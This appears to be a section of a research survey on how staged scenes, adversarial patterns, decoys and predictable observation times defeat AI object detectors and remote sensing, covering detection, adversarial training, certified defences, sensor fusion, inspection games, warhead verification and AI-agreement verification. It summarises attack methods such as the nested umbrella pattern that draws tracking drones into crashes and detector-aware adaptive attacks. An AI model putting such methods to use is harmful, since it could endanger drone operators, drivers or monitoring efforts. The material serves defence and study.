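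Motion is a better test for fabricated objects. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a method that predicts where each object in a laser scan should be next and compares that with where the detector finds it. The paper reports a 98% detection success rate for phantom cars that attackers create with false laser signals. Those attackers have to invent plausible motion for the phantom, whereas a decoy on wheels naturally moves like a vehicle.

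### Consistency across views and scales

A real truck looks like a truck from many heights and angles, but a printed pattern often works only within a certain range. In the RAND trial, for example, the patterns stopped interfering with the detectors above about 100 feet. An observer can therefore take several images, or shrink and enlarge one, and look for a detection that appears and disappears when it shouldn't. Measured rates are scarce here too. Man and colleagues mention a method that compares views from several cameras, but it detects only attacks that disable a camera.

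*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) shows how a pattern can be made to work at changing distances. The drones it attacks follow a person by keeping the box around that person at a constant size. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person moves away, the drone flies closer. When the person opens an umbrella printed with the pattern, the tracking program locks onto a small part of it, which shrinks the box and draws the drone in. With an ordinary pattern, the box stays on that same part as the drone approaches, so the pattern has no further effect. Xie and colleagues therefore computed a nested pattern, in which the program keeps locking onto smaller parts.

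The team tested this on the ground, with an experimenter carrying the drone as the tracking program directed. Four umbrellas with the ordinary version never brought the drone within half a metre, while two with the nested version did so every time. The attack also worked on products whose software the team didn't know. In ten flights each, a DJI Neo crashed six times and a HoverAir eight times, although these flights used an umbrella with the ordinary version.

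A manipulator can even exploit the changing viewpoint. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage that looks slightly different to a detector from each angle. As a self-driving car passes, the differences add up to a smooth false movement, and the car brakes unnecessarily. A check for sudden jumps would find little. The paper concludes that combining sensors and checking consistency reduce the weakness but do not remove it.

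### Physics and context

Shadows offer a simple physical check. An object of height h casts a shadow on level ground of length

L = h/tan(e),

where e is the height of the sun above the horizon, measured as an angle. A truck three metres high casts a three-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees, which is ten pixels in an image with 0.3-metre pixels. An aircraft painted on the ground casts none, and a painted shadow would match the sun only briefly each day. The check needs sunshine, and a decoy of the right height passes it. It also says nothing about a truck under a tarpaulin, where the shadow is correct for a covered heap of that height.

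Context checks test whether the objects in a scene belong together. Man and colleagues give the example that a traffic sign is more likely to appear near a car than near a sink. An airfield with twenty bombers but no fuel trucks or tyre marks would be similarly odd. These checks need several objects in view, and Man and colleagues warn that attackers can adapt to them. At an airfield, an attacker might park a few old fuel trucks beside decoy bombers.

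*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model for detection. In its case studies, the model receives seven successive frames of data from a self-driving car. It detects when a stop sign turns into a speed limit sign, when the car ahead jumps into the next lane and when the car ahead turns into a stop sign. But the attack in these studies starts in the fourth frame, so the model can compare it with three unaffected frames. People who arrange a scene normally finish before the sensor arrives, which leaves no earlier frames for comparison.

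A related check, *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), tests whether an object's parts fit its label. Xie and colleagues rebuilt the system to check the pose of a person followed by a drone. It raised false alarms in 3.7% of normal cases and detected the patterned umbrella in 88.8%, but a plain umbrella also set off the alarm in 66.3% of cases. Most of the apparent detection was therefore a reaction to an umbrella covering the body. Some of this may be due to the rebuilding, since Xie and colleagues had to retrain one part and adapt the system to a different kind of tracker. But the comparison shows why the harmless scenes in a test should include ordinary clutter as well as empty scenes.

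### Searching for odd-looking regions

Software can search for a printed pattern meant to fool a detector, rather than for a contradiction. Such a pattern must be visible to the camera, and its texture is usually rare in ordinary scenes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchZero, a method that marks the pixels that seem to belong to such a pattern and replaces them with an average colour before the image reaches the detector. PatchZero's tests included a standard set of aerial and satellite scenes. IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, found in preliminary work that patterns may fool detectors in overhead images but are easy to find, and it questioned whether they should be called camouflage.

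Manipulators can evade a search for strange textures by using things that look ordinary. Earlier sections described plain painted squares, patterns that resemble rust, and tyres on the wings of bombers.

*Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) compares how well 20 models recognise manipulated satellite images. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, published it in June 2026. The models included ordinary image models, models already trained on satellite images, and vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. They had to distinguish authentic images from three kinds of manipulation: AI-generated changes, faint changes to individual pixels, and adversarial patches (patterns confined to one area).

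Most of the models' mistakes involved confusing authentic images with images that had faint pixel changes. The models were better at recognising AI-generated changes and patches, as long as the test images resembled the training images. They did worse on new variants of the manipulations and on images from other sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a good benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will screen images reliably in practice.

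The result for patches is weak evidence about printed ones. The study's summary describes all three families as manipulations of images and doesn't mention printing a pattern or photographing it from above, so the patches were probably pasted in digitally. A pasted patch can have sharper edges than the rest of the image and lack its noise, and a model can learn to recognise those traces without learning anything about the pattern. A photograph of a real printed sheet would lack those traces. Testing the same 20 models on such photographs would show how much the models had relied on the traces.

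### Do vision-language models notice?

An analyst could also ask a vision-language model whether something in an image looks wrong. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) tried this on APRICOT, 873 photographs of real scenes that each contain a printed adversarial pattern. Google's Gemini 2.0, given no examples, was right 56% to 63% of the time, depending on the size of the pattern.

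Kazoom and colleagues then gave the models examples of known adversarial patterns. Their program divides the image into a grid, summarises each cell's appearance as a list of numbers, and searches a database of known patterns for similar ones. It then gives the model the image and the closest matches, with a prompt to judge whether the image contains an adversarial pattern. With four examples, Gemini was right 94% to 98% of the time. Three other models improved about as much. A method that used no language model and flagged every cell resembling a known pattern scored 57% to 70%.

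If every APRICOT photograph contains a pattern, the accuracy on those photographs measures how often the model detects a pattern but not how often it reports one that isn't there. Kazoom and colleagues also give results for exact pattern sizes in pixels and say they placed patterns at random, which suggests that they pasted some of them into the images. They acknowledge that the method depends on a database that contains something like the new pattern.

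*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) avoids the database by using a vision-language model to learn what unattacked images look like and flagging images that differ. This makes the method less dependent on known attacks, but it focuses on faint changes that people can't easily see. A painted aircraft isn't a faint change, and the software won't necessarily flag it as unusual.

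Gemini 2.0 is now old, and newer models may do better without examples. But these studies all concern computed patterns, so they don't show whether a model would recognise that a painted bomber is only paint, or flag that the tarpaulin could be hiding something.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is manipulated, and the detector catches 95% of manipulated scenes and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. The probability that an alert is real is

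(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0094,

or about 0.9%. In a million scenes, 100 are manipulated and the detector finds 95 of them, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, checking them all takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work, to find 95 cases.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or 1 in 10,500. Current test sets are far too small to demonstrate this. Kazoom and colleagues also used a set of 400 images, half of them clean. If a detector raised no false alarm on 200 clean images, the formula used earlier for the toy cars would give an upper limit of

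1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%.

It would take about 32,000 clean images without a single false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.0095%.

Passing the 10,094 alerts to a second detector with the same error rates would leave about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones, raising the share of real alerts to 47%. This assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, but a plain umbrella or a roof with an unusual advertisement may well set off both.

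Choosing where to look also helps. At sites where analysts have reason to expect manipulation in 1 scene out of 10, 91% of the same detector's alerts would be real. The detector could therefore be useful at a depot whose owner has cheated before, even if it is useless for screening a whole country.

### Attackers who know the detector

The 95% in this example assumes that manipulators ignore the detector. If they have a copy, they can add it to the calculation that produces the pattern. In the notation used earlier for printed patterns, they would minimise

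E[C(v(P)) + d·A(v(P))] + a·N(P) + b·T(P),

where A is the detector's alarm score and d sets how much weight to give to avoiding it. The search then looks for patterns that fool the image software without setting off the alarm. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that ten published detectors of adversarial images failed against attackers who took them into account. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them in this way.

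The later history of PercepGuard shows how much the choice of attack matters.

| Test of PercepGuard | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Adversarial patterns, attacker unaware of the check | Up to 99% |
| Attacker aware of it, check uses boxes only | 85.6% |
| Attacker aware of it, check also uses speeds (simulation) | 99% |
| Small shifts in the boxes | 4 of 400 |
| Patterned umbrella, attacker unaware | 60.7% |
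| Patterned umbrella, attacker aware | 2.8% |

The first three results come from Man and colleagues. The fourth comes from *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which describes an attack that leaves the label correct but moves the bounding box slightly, so that a self-driving car misjudges where another vehicle is going. There was little for PercepGuard to detect because it checks for wrong labels.

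The umbrella results are from Xie and colleagues, who redesigned their pattern so that the false box would keep the shape and movement of a pedestrian's box. Avoiding the check did not weaken the attack, whose average success score on recorded videos was 54% before the redesign and 57% after it. However, they tested the version of PercepGuard that uses only boxes, so the result may not hold for the version that also uses speeds, which Man and colleagues had added to deal with informed attackers.

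VOGUES did little better. The redesigned umbrella set off the rebuilt version in 52.4% of cases, less often than the plain one. Muller and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker needs changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking programs. That is a serious obstacle if the changes must be faint, but an umbrella can be printed in any colours the printer allows. Xie and colleagues also tried VisionGuard, which compares a drone's movements with a prediction from its recent flight. In simulation it missed their attack at every threshold they tried, even those that raised false alarms in a normal flight.

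Adaptive tests assume a well-informed attacker, which somebody hiding trucks from a foreign satellite usually isn't. But Zaveri and Maiya's models did worse on variants of the manipulation that weren't in their training data, even though no attacker had adjusted those variants to avoid detection. The depot owner might therefore get past a detector he knows nothing about by using a design its makers didn't think of.

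## How can a sensing system be made harder to mislead?

A sensing system can resist a staged scene without recognising it as staged. Engineers can train image software to be less affected by misleading patterns, and operators can change which sensors the system relies on and when those sensors collect data.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, engineers compute a pattern that fools the current version of a model, add it to training images with the correct labels, and adjust the model until it gets them right. They then compute a new pattern against the adjusted model and repeat. In symbols, they look for the internal numbers θ that make this as small as possible:

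E[max over allowed patterns P of Loss(θ, x with P, c)]

Here x is a training image, c is its correct label, E is the average over images, and Loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The maximum stands for the attacker's best pattern.

Training a detector on misleading patterns protects it only against patterns like the ones the engineers allowed in training. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that training a person detector on small patches alone gave poor protection against clothing covered in a computed texture. Doubling the patch size made the detector less robust, perhaps because a large patch hides so much of the person that the model has little to learn from. They had more success combining small patches with faint changes to the whole image. With this training, one detector reached an average precision (AP) of 60.2% and 56.4% against two clothing textures. They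 report the first figure as a 29.7% improvement over the best earlier defence.

A model's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) compared standard detectors on overhead images under four white-box attacks. A different detector did best against each attack. VFNet, which did best against one, wasn't in the top five against any of the others.

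Adversarial training can also worsen a model's performance when it isn't under attack. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites losses of up to 20% in classifiers' accuracy on unattacked images, and a 36% fall in mean average precision for one object detector. This fits the earlier account of non-robust features, since a model that stops using them is harder to fool but has less information to use. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports no such loss for robots, but its attacks fabricated data by injecting signals into the sensors.

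Another difficulty with overhead images is that an operator may have only a few hundred labelled pictures of a site. Wang and colleagues had 780 training images of the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed. They tried fine-tuning a detector (training an existing model further on local images) against computed patterns, but the results were unstable and poor in every test.

Their own method, ARMOR, blacks out everything outside the labelled cars and puts squares of random pixels on the cars, so that the model learns to recognise a car from what remains visible. It doesn't compute any patterns during training. The last stage mixes the original pictures back in. Without that stage, the detector reported many cars that weren't there. The table compares the detectors' average confidence in the cars.

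| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital pattern computed for the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital pattern computed for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed pattern on a car roof | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no pattern | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed pattern | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR reduced accuracy only slightly on the street it was trained for, but much more when the toy cars' motion blurred the picture. The strongest attack Wang and colleagues tried, a pattern computed from a random starting point, lowered ARMOR's average to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

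ARMOR's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning almost disappears when measured by AP. The pattern that cut the ordinary detector's confidence to 0.14 still left it with an AP of 0.95, against 0.97 for ARMOR. The ordinary detector gave the cars low scores, but still scored them above nearly everything else in the picture. On this street, lowering the confidence threshold would probably have recovered most of them with few false alarms. That might not work at a depot full of truck-shaped containers. The cameras were on a building and a drone, so the results provide little evidence about satellite images.

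### A guarantee from masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one for image classifiers, assuming that the attacker controls one patch of limited size anywhere in the image.

1. The program covers part of the image with a blank square and asks the classifier for a label. It repeats this with the square in 36 overlapping positions, chosen so that at least one square covers the whole patch wherever it is.
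2. If all 36 labels agree, the program returns that label.
3. If they disagree, the program goes back to each square that produced a minority label and adds a second square, again in all 36 positions. If every answer matches the minority label, the program returns it.
4. If no minority label passes, the program returns the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the unattacked image correctly under every possible pair of squares. Suppose this holds for a picture of a truck, and an attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier label it "shed". One of the 36 squares covers the patch completely, and with that square in place the classifier labels the image "truck", so the 36 labels can't all be "shed".

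Suppose "shed" is a minority label. The square that produced it must have left some of the patch visible. In the second round, one of the added squares covers the patch and restores the answer "truck", so the answers disagree and the program rejects "shed". If "truck" is the minority label instead, the square that hides the patch passes the second round, because the classifier is right wherever the second square goes. The program then returns "truck" without falling back on the majority label. The argument holds whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows.

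Xiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best version guaranteed the right answer for 62.1% of test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. The guaranteed share fell to 46.1% for a patch covering about 8% of the image and 20.5% for one covering a quarter.

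The main drawback is computing time. The program runs the classifier 36 times if all the labels agree, and up to 36 × 36 = 1,296 times if they don't. It took about 0.67 seconds per image on average. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but gave its guarantee for only 44.3% of images. *PatchCURE* (2023) tries to reduce the computing time.

The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the operator assumed. A second patch also weakens it, even when the operator plans for two. In a sample of 500 images, the guarantee held for 63.2% with one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% with two covering 1% each. The operator has to know the correct label to check the condition, so these percentages describe a test set and don't certify a new picture of the depot. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that already contain a patch.

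A truck seen from above is an especially hard case because the pattern covers so much of it. Suppose software examines a ten-metre square of ground around a six-metre truck with a two-metre pattern on its roof. Each blank square must be about 3.3 metres wide to ensure that at least one of its 36 positions covers the whole pattern. Two of these squares end to end would hide most of the truck. The classifier would probably get some of those pictures wrong, and a single wrong answer would void the guarantee.

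Guarantees are weaker still for object detectors. Li and colleagues say that certified methods for detectors are slow and work only against very small changes. According to Wang and colleagues, one such method, ObjectSeeker, fails against several patches or a large one, and another needs thousands of runs per frame. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the masking idea to classifiers that give an image several labels. This is a step towards detection, but it doesn't locate the objects.

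Guaranteeing an alarm is easier than guaranteeing the right answer. Xiang and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, which achieved guarantees for up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against the 2% patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. A self-driving car can't do much with an alarm, but an analyst studying a depot can look at the image. The depot's owner could still set off alarms on purpose to waste the analyst's time.

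### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals, because a printed pattern that fools a camera wouldn't fool the others. They didn't test a combined system against an attack.

How much using several sensors helps depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose a manipulator has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently of the others.

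| The system reports a truck if | Chance of hiding a truck | Chance that a decoy works |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor finds one | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| At least two find one | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three find one | 65.7% | 2.7% |

An observer who mostly fears missing hidden trucks should act on a single detection and accept that decoys will waste some effort. A majority vote gives only modest protection against either hidden trucks or decoys.

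These figures hold only if the sensors are fooled independently. If whatever fools one sensor always fools the other two, every entry in the table becomes 30%, and the extra sensors add nothing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accident in which nobody was trying to deceive the system. In March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, but two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

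The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep that record, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system should keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new detection to that model regardless of the detection's label.

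A manipulator can also try to make sensors fail together, as with the object described earlier whose shape misled a camera and a lidar at once. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn that combining sensors can amplify an attack, since one corrupted input can affect everything the system computes later. A camera is therefore best paired with a sensor that measures something physically different and whose software reaches its own conclusion before the results are combined.

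### Analysing several scales

RAND also suggests enlarging and shrinking each image and giving the copies to models trained for different object sizes. A pattern may work at one scale, but Zhang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely to work at all of them. A person could then review any image on which the models disagree. If running several models takes too much computing, Zhang and colleagues recommend a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which would force an attacker to use an enormous pattern.

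The results of their drone trial fit this idea, but the trial didn't test the defence itself. Attackers can prepare for it, as with the nested umbrella pattern in the previous section. Resizing also can't add detail the sensor never recorded. A truck that is 20 pixels long can shrink only a little before it becomes unrecognisable, so the method is more useful for sharp drone video than for satellite images.

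### Secret and replaceable models

In RAND's test of secrecy on small photographs, the classifier was right 73% of the time before the attacks. An earlier section gave the best and worst cases from that test, and the table adds the cases in between.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
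| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping every detail secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, and the classifier was useless in every case. Zhang and colleagues still recommend secrecy because it makes the attacker spend more on data and substitute models. They acknowledge that revealing the details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their test, and that the attacker's photographs may have been unusually similar to the defender's.

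Replacing the model may help more. Wang and colleagues tested a pattern computed for the YOLOv3 detector on a much smaller detector, YOLOv11 nano. After ordinary fine-tuning, the pattern lowered the smaller detector's confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55, compared with a drop from 0.96 to 0.36 for the fine-tuned YOLOv3. This is only one pattern and one replacement, but the test used overhead images of cars, which resemble the depot case more than RAND's photographs do.

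An operator could keep spare models ready in case somebody steals the one in use. RAND tried this by training three models, each on a third of the training data. Under an attack by someone who knew neither the data nor the design, these models were right 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything. The spares were weaker because each was trained on less data, so the precaution did more harm than good. Shuffling the pixels in a secret way before analysis made attacks much less effective, but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20%.

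### Human review

People who check only the objects that the software reports, as in RAND's scenario, can expose decoys but not hidden trucks. To find those, somebody also has to look at a random share of the images that the software calls empty. If reviewers check 2% of such images, and a patterned truck stands in 50 of them, the chance that they look at it at least once is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

Human review takes little effort and works well against garish patterns, because a person can usually see a truck under one. It doesn't help with a tarpaulin, which hides the truck from the reviewer too. Decoys can also overload the reviewers until the observer has to ignore the software. But each decoy that the reviewers recognise gives engineers a new example for retraining, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas a truck that stays hidden does not.

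### The retraining race

After engineers retrain a detector to resist one pattern, the owner can design another. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which the side that was quicker to notice and replace a defeated system gained the advantage.

Suppose the owner starts work on a new pattern whenever the old one stops working. The share of time during which he has a working pattern is

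(time to notice + time to retrain) / (time to notice + time to retrain + time to design a new pattern).

If the observer takes 30 days to notice and 5 days to retrain, and the owner then takes 14 days to design a replacement, his patterns work for 35 of every 49 days, or 71% of the time. Retraining in one day would reduce this only to 69%, while noticing in two days would reduce it to 33%.

Noticing is also the stage the observer controls least. RAND expects engineers to take days to weeks to develop a response and hours to distribute it as a software update, but does not estimate how long noticing will take. Random checks of "empty" images shorten this stage, which is the slowest, so they are more valuable than they seem.

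The formula assumes that the owner knows at once when a pattern has failed. Someone hiding from a foreign satellite rarely knows this, and may go on using a useless pattern for months. On the other hand, an owner with several patterns in reserve could change them on a schedule and almost never be without a working one. Repainting a large roof every few days is much harder than updating software, which favours the observer. But a retrained detector may resist only the design it was retrained on, and RAND retrained its radar detector on only one design.

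### Unpredictable collection

None of these measures helps if the yard is empty whenever the satellite passes. To counter observation gaming, the observer has to change when and where the sensors collect data.

A simple inspection game shows how often they need to look. Suppose the depot owner gains g if he cheats undetected and loses L if the observer catches him. The observer inspects with probability i and always recognises cheating. The owner's expected gain from cheating is

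(1 − i)g − iL,

which is negative when i > g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 1/10. Inspecting a little more than 10% of the time is enough to make cheating a losing bet, provided the owner can't tell which times those will be.

The US air-monitoring calendar shows why that condition matters. Monitors that run every sixth day cover 17% of days, which would be above the threshold in this example. But the EPA publishes the dates, so the chance of a measurement is 100% on one day and zero on the next five. Choosing the same number of days at random would give every day a 17% chance of measurement without adding laboratory work. The EPA would also have to keep the dates from the local agencies, which is difficult because their staff run the monitors.

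The observer also has to keep inspecting after finding nothing for a long time. If they cut back to save money, the chance of inspection drops below 10% and the owner gains by cheating again. Suppose an inspection costs the observer 1 and catching a cheat is worth 50 to them. If the observer doesn't commit to an inspection rate, the owner ends up cheating 2% of the time, just often enough for inspections to cover their cost. That 2% depends only on the cost of an inspection and the value of catching a cheat, so a larger fine L would lead the observer to inspect less often without reducing cheating. An observer who commits in advance to inspecting 11% of the time can deter cheating altogether.

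Real inspections also miss things. If an inspection recognises cheating with probability d, the condition becomes

i × d > g/(g + L).

To deter the owner, an inspection that catches half of all cheating has to take place more than 20% of the time. If it catches less than 10%, even constant inspection won't be enough. A tarpaulin that stays in place all week brings an ordinary camera's chance of catching cheating close to zero, so no inspection schedule that relies on that camera will deter the owner.

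Random timing is harder with satellites, because their passes are predictable. If one flies over at 10:30 every day and photographs the depot on randomly chosen days, the owner can clear the yard at 10:30 every morning. The time of day has to be random too, which requires satellites in different orbits or aircraft that can arrive unannounced. The observation also has to leave the owner too little time to react. Even a surprise laboratory test would have left Volkswagen's software enough time.

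Choosing places at random works in a similar way. A mobile monitor that visits randomly chosen districts prevents a town from cleaning up only the area around a fixed monitor. The observer can also examine a random sample of the owner's stored camera images, so that the owner can't pick the flattering ones. But the owner can still switch a camera off or delete images before the sample is drawn.

### Which defence answers which lever

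| Lever | Defences | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Scene arrangement with a pattern | Adversarial training, certified masking, several scales, replaced or retrained models, random human review | Patterns unlike those in training, or larger than the masks allow for |
| Scene arrangement with a cover | A sensor that measures something physically different | A cover that also blocks that sensor |
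| Scene arrangement with a decoy | Human review, scene-consistency checks, requiring several sensors to agree | A decoy with the right shape, echo and heat |
| Observation gaming | Random times and places, denser coverage | Anyone who can react before the sensor looks |
| Record selection | Samples that the observer chooses, worst-case filling of missing data | Gaps that the observer has to excuse |

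One defence can't replace another. A detector that resists every printed pattern still can't find trucks that come and go at night, and observing at random times won't reveal a truck that stays under a tarpaulin. An owner who meets a better detector will probably switch to the cheapest method it doesn't cover, so an observer with a limited budget should first address tarpaulins and predictable observation times.

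## Can sensors verify compliance when the monitored party controls the scene?

Unlike someone watching a depot by satellite, arms-control inspectors can often bring their own sensors and stand next to them, but the inspected country still decides what to put in front of the sensors.

### A working detector and a fake warhead

Suppose a treaty requires a country, known as the host, to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads. The host presents a container that it says holds a warhead. Inspectors have to be sure that their detector works, that nobody has changed its output, and that the object in the container is a warhead. Tamper-evident hardware and signed records help with the first two but not the third. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) warns that the host could dismantle "hoax objects" and keep the real warheads in a secret reserve. This would be scene arrangement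 with a decoy, since the detector would measure the hoax accurately.

A detailed image would expose most hoaxes, but it would also reveal the warhead's design, which could help an adversary develop countermeasures. A verification method therefore has to accept real warheads, reject hoaxes and keep the design secret. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, worries about secrecy had prevented any practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years.

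Inspectors could check only a few attributes, such as whether the object contains plutonium. But the attributes have to describe real warheads specifically, so the list may itself be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. The alternative is a template, a warhead that the inspectors have already accepted as genuine. In the notation used earlier, with o for the object and o* for the template, they accept the object if

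s(o) = s(o*), within the noise.

The inspectors can make this comparison without learning either reading. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested a method that Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed for this. The host preloads each detector with the count that, added to the template's, gives a fixed total. If the template lets 300 neutrons through to a detector, the host preloads 700, and a matching object brings the total to 1,000. When the objects match, every detector ends up with the same total, so the inspectors learn only that they match. To stop the host from preparing detectors to suit a hoax, the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the template and which on the object. A set prepared for the hoax then has a 50% chance of being used on the template, where it gives the wrong totals.

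In the experiment, objects practically identical to the reference passed, and objects that differed significantly failed. The test objects were simple, so the result doesn't show how close a carefully made hoax could come. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), the neutron method developed at Princeton protects secrets well, while an earlier MIT system that identifies particular isotopes rejects hoaxes better but may leak some information.

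### Where the template comes from

If the template and the object are copies of the same hoax, they will match in every comparison. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* states that the usefulness of every measurement depends on the template's authenticity. It leaves open how to establish that authenticity, because the answer requires classified knowledge of the chain of custody, the record of who has held each warhead and where.

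*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. A country relies on its deployed warheads to deter attack, so they are probably real. The host could put hoaxes on a few missiles without weakening its forces much, but it wouldn't know which missiles the inspectors would choose. If 5% of the deployed warheads of one type were hoaxes and the inspectors compared three chosen at random, the chance that all three were hoaxes would be about 1 in 8,000.

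The inspectors then have to keep track of the template. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts tamper-evident seals with unique identifiers on containers of nuclear material, and its inspectors examine the seals on later visits. A seal can show whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it, but not what was inside at the time. The inspectors therefore need good reason to believe the warhead is genuine before they seal it. An unbroken chain of custody then lets them rely on that judgment for years.

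Protecting the host's secrets can also make the equipment harder to trust. An information barrier processes the detector's data and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that this moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier, because somebody must now prove that the barrier has no hidden function that leaks or falsifies data. The paper aims to remove the need to authenticate the digital hardware that earlier systems used to record the measurements. Even then, the inspectors would still need a genuine template.

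Even if the inspectors correctly authenticate all 100 warheads, they learn nothing about warheads the host never declared.

### What sensors could show about a data centre

Undeclared sites are also a problem for proposals to verify international agreements on AI. Such an agreement might limit the amount of computing used to train a single system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Satellites are mainly useful for finding undeclared data centres.

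*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discuss what can be observed from outside.

| Method | What it could show | What it leaves open | How an owner might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite images | Construction, power infrastructure and large cooling units | Whether the site does AI work, or is a data centre at all | Build underground |
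| Thermal images | A building that stays at nearly the same temperature all day | What the computers are doing | Carry the heat away, for example into a large body of water |
| Electricity data | Roughly how much computing the site could do | What the computers are doing | Put the data centre inside a power station |

Wasil and colleagues consider thermal imaging particularly promising because the heat from a data centre's many chips is hard to mask. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the owner can move the heat but can't get rid of it. Underground construction also leaves traces, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already use geophysical methods to look for signs of it.

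An electricity reading gives only a rough estimate of computing. Suppose a site draws 14 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The site then has about 10,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that on average, the total for 30 days is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

According to Wasil and colleagues, that is about what developers used to train the most powerful systems of 2024. But the chips might run at anywhere from 20% to 60% of their top speed, so the same reading fits totals from 0.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁵. If the legal limit were 10²⁵, an inspector couldn't tell from the reading whether the owner had broken it, or whether the chips had done one long training run or spent a month answering users' questions.

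A decoy could exploit a limit on inspections. The New START treaty between the US and Russia, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. A few empty buildings with large cooling units on the roof might use up several of them. Fooling a thermal camera as well would be much more expensive, because the owner would have to pay for the power to produce the heat.

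### Why the proposals combine methods

Sensors can be cross-checked by comparing a site's electricity use with the heat it gives off. A site that draws 14 megawatts but gives off little heat warrants a visit. But the owner can sometimes make several sensors less useful with a single decision, such as putting a data centre inside a thermal power station. A station that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity may give off another 2,000 as waste heat, so a 14-megawatt data centre would add less than 1% to that heat. The station's cooling equipment and heavy power lines also make the data centre harder to recognise in ordinary images.

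Wasil and colleagues therefore combine remote sensing with methods that don't depend on the scene, such as customs records, financial data and whistleblowers. They call this a "Swiss cheese" model, in which one method makes up for the weaknesses of another. Hiding a data centre inside a power station doesn't remove the chips from import records or stop the people who work there from reporting it. Satellite images can still help inspectors decide where to go, and the IAEA uses them partly for this purpose.

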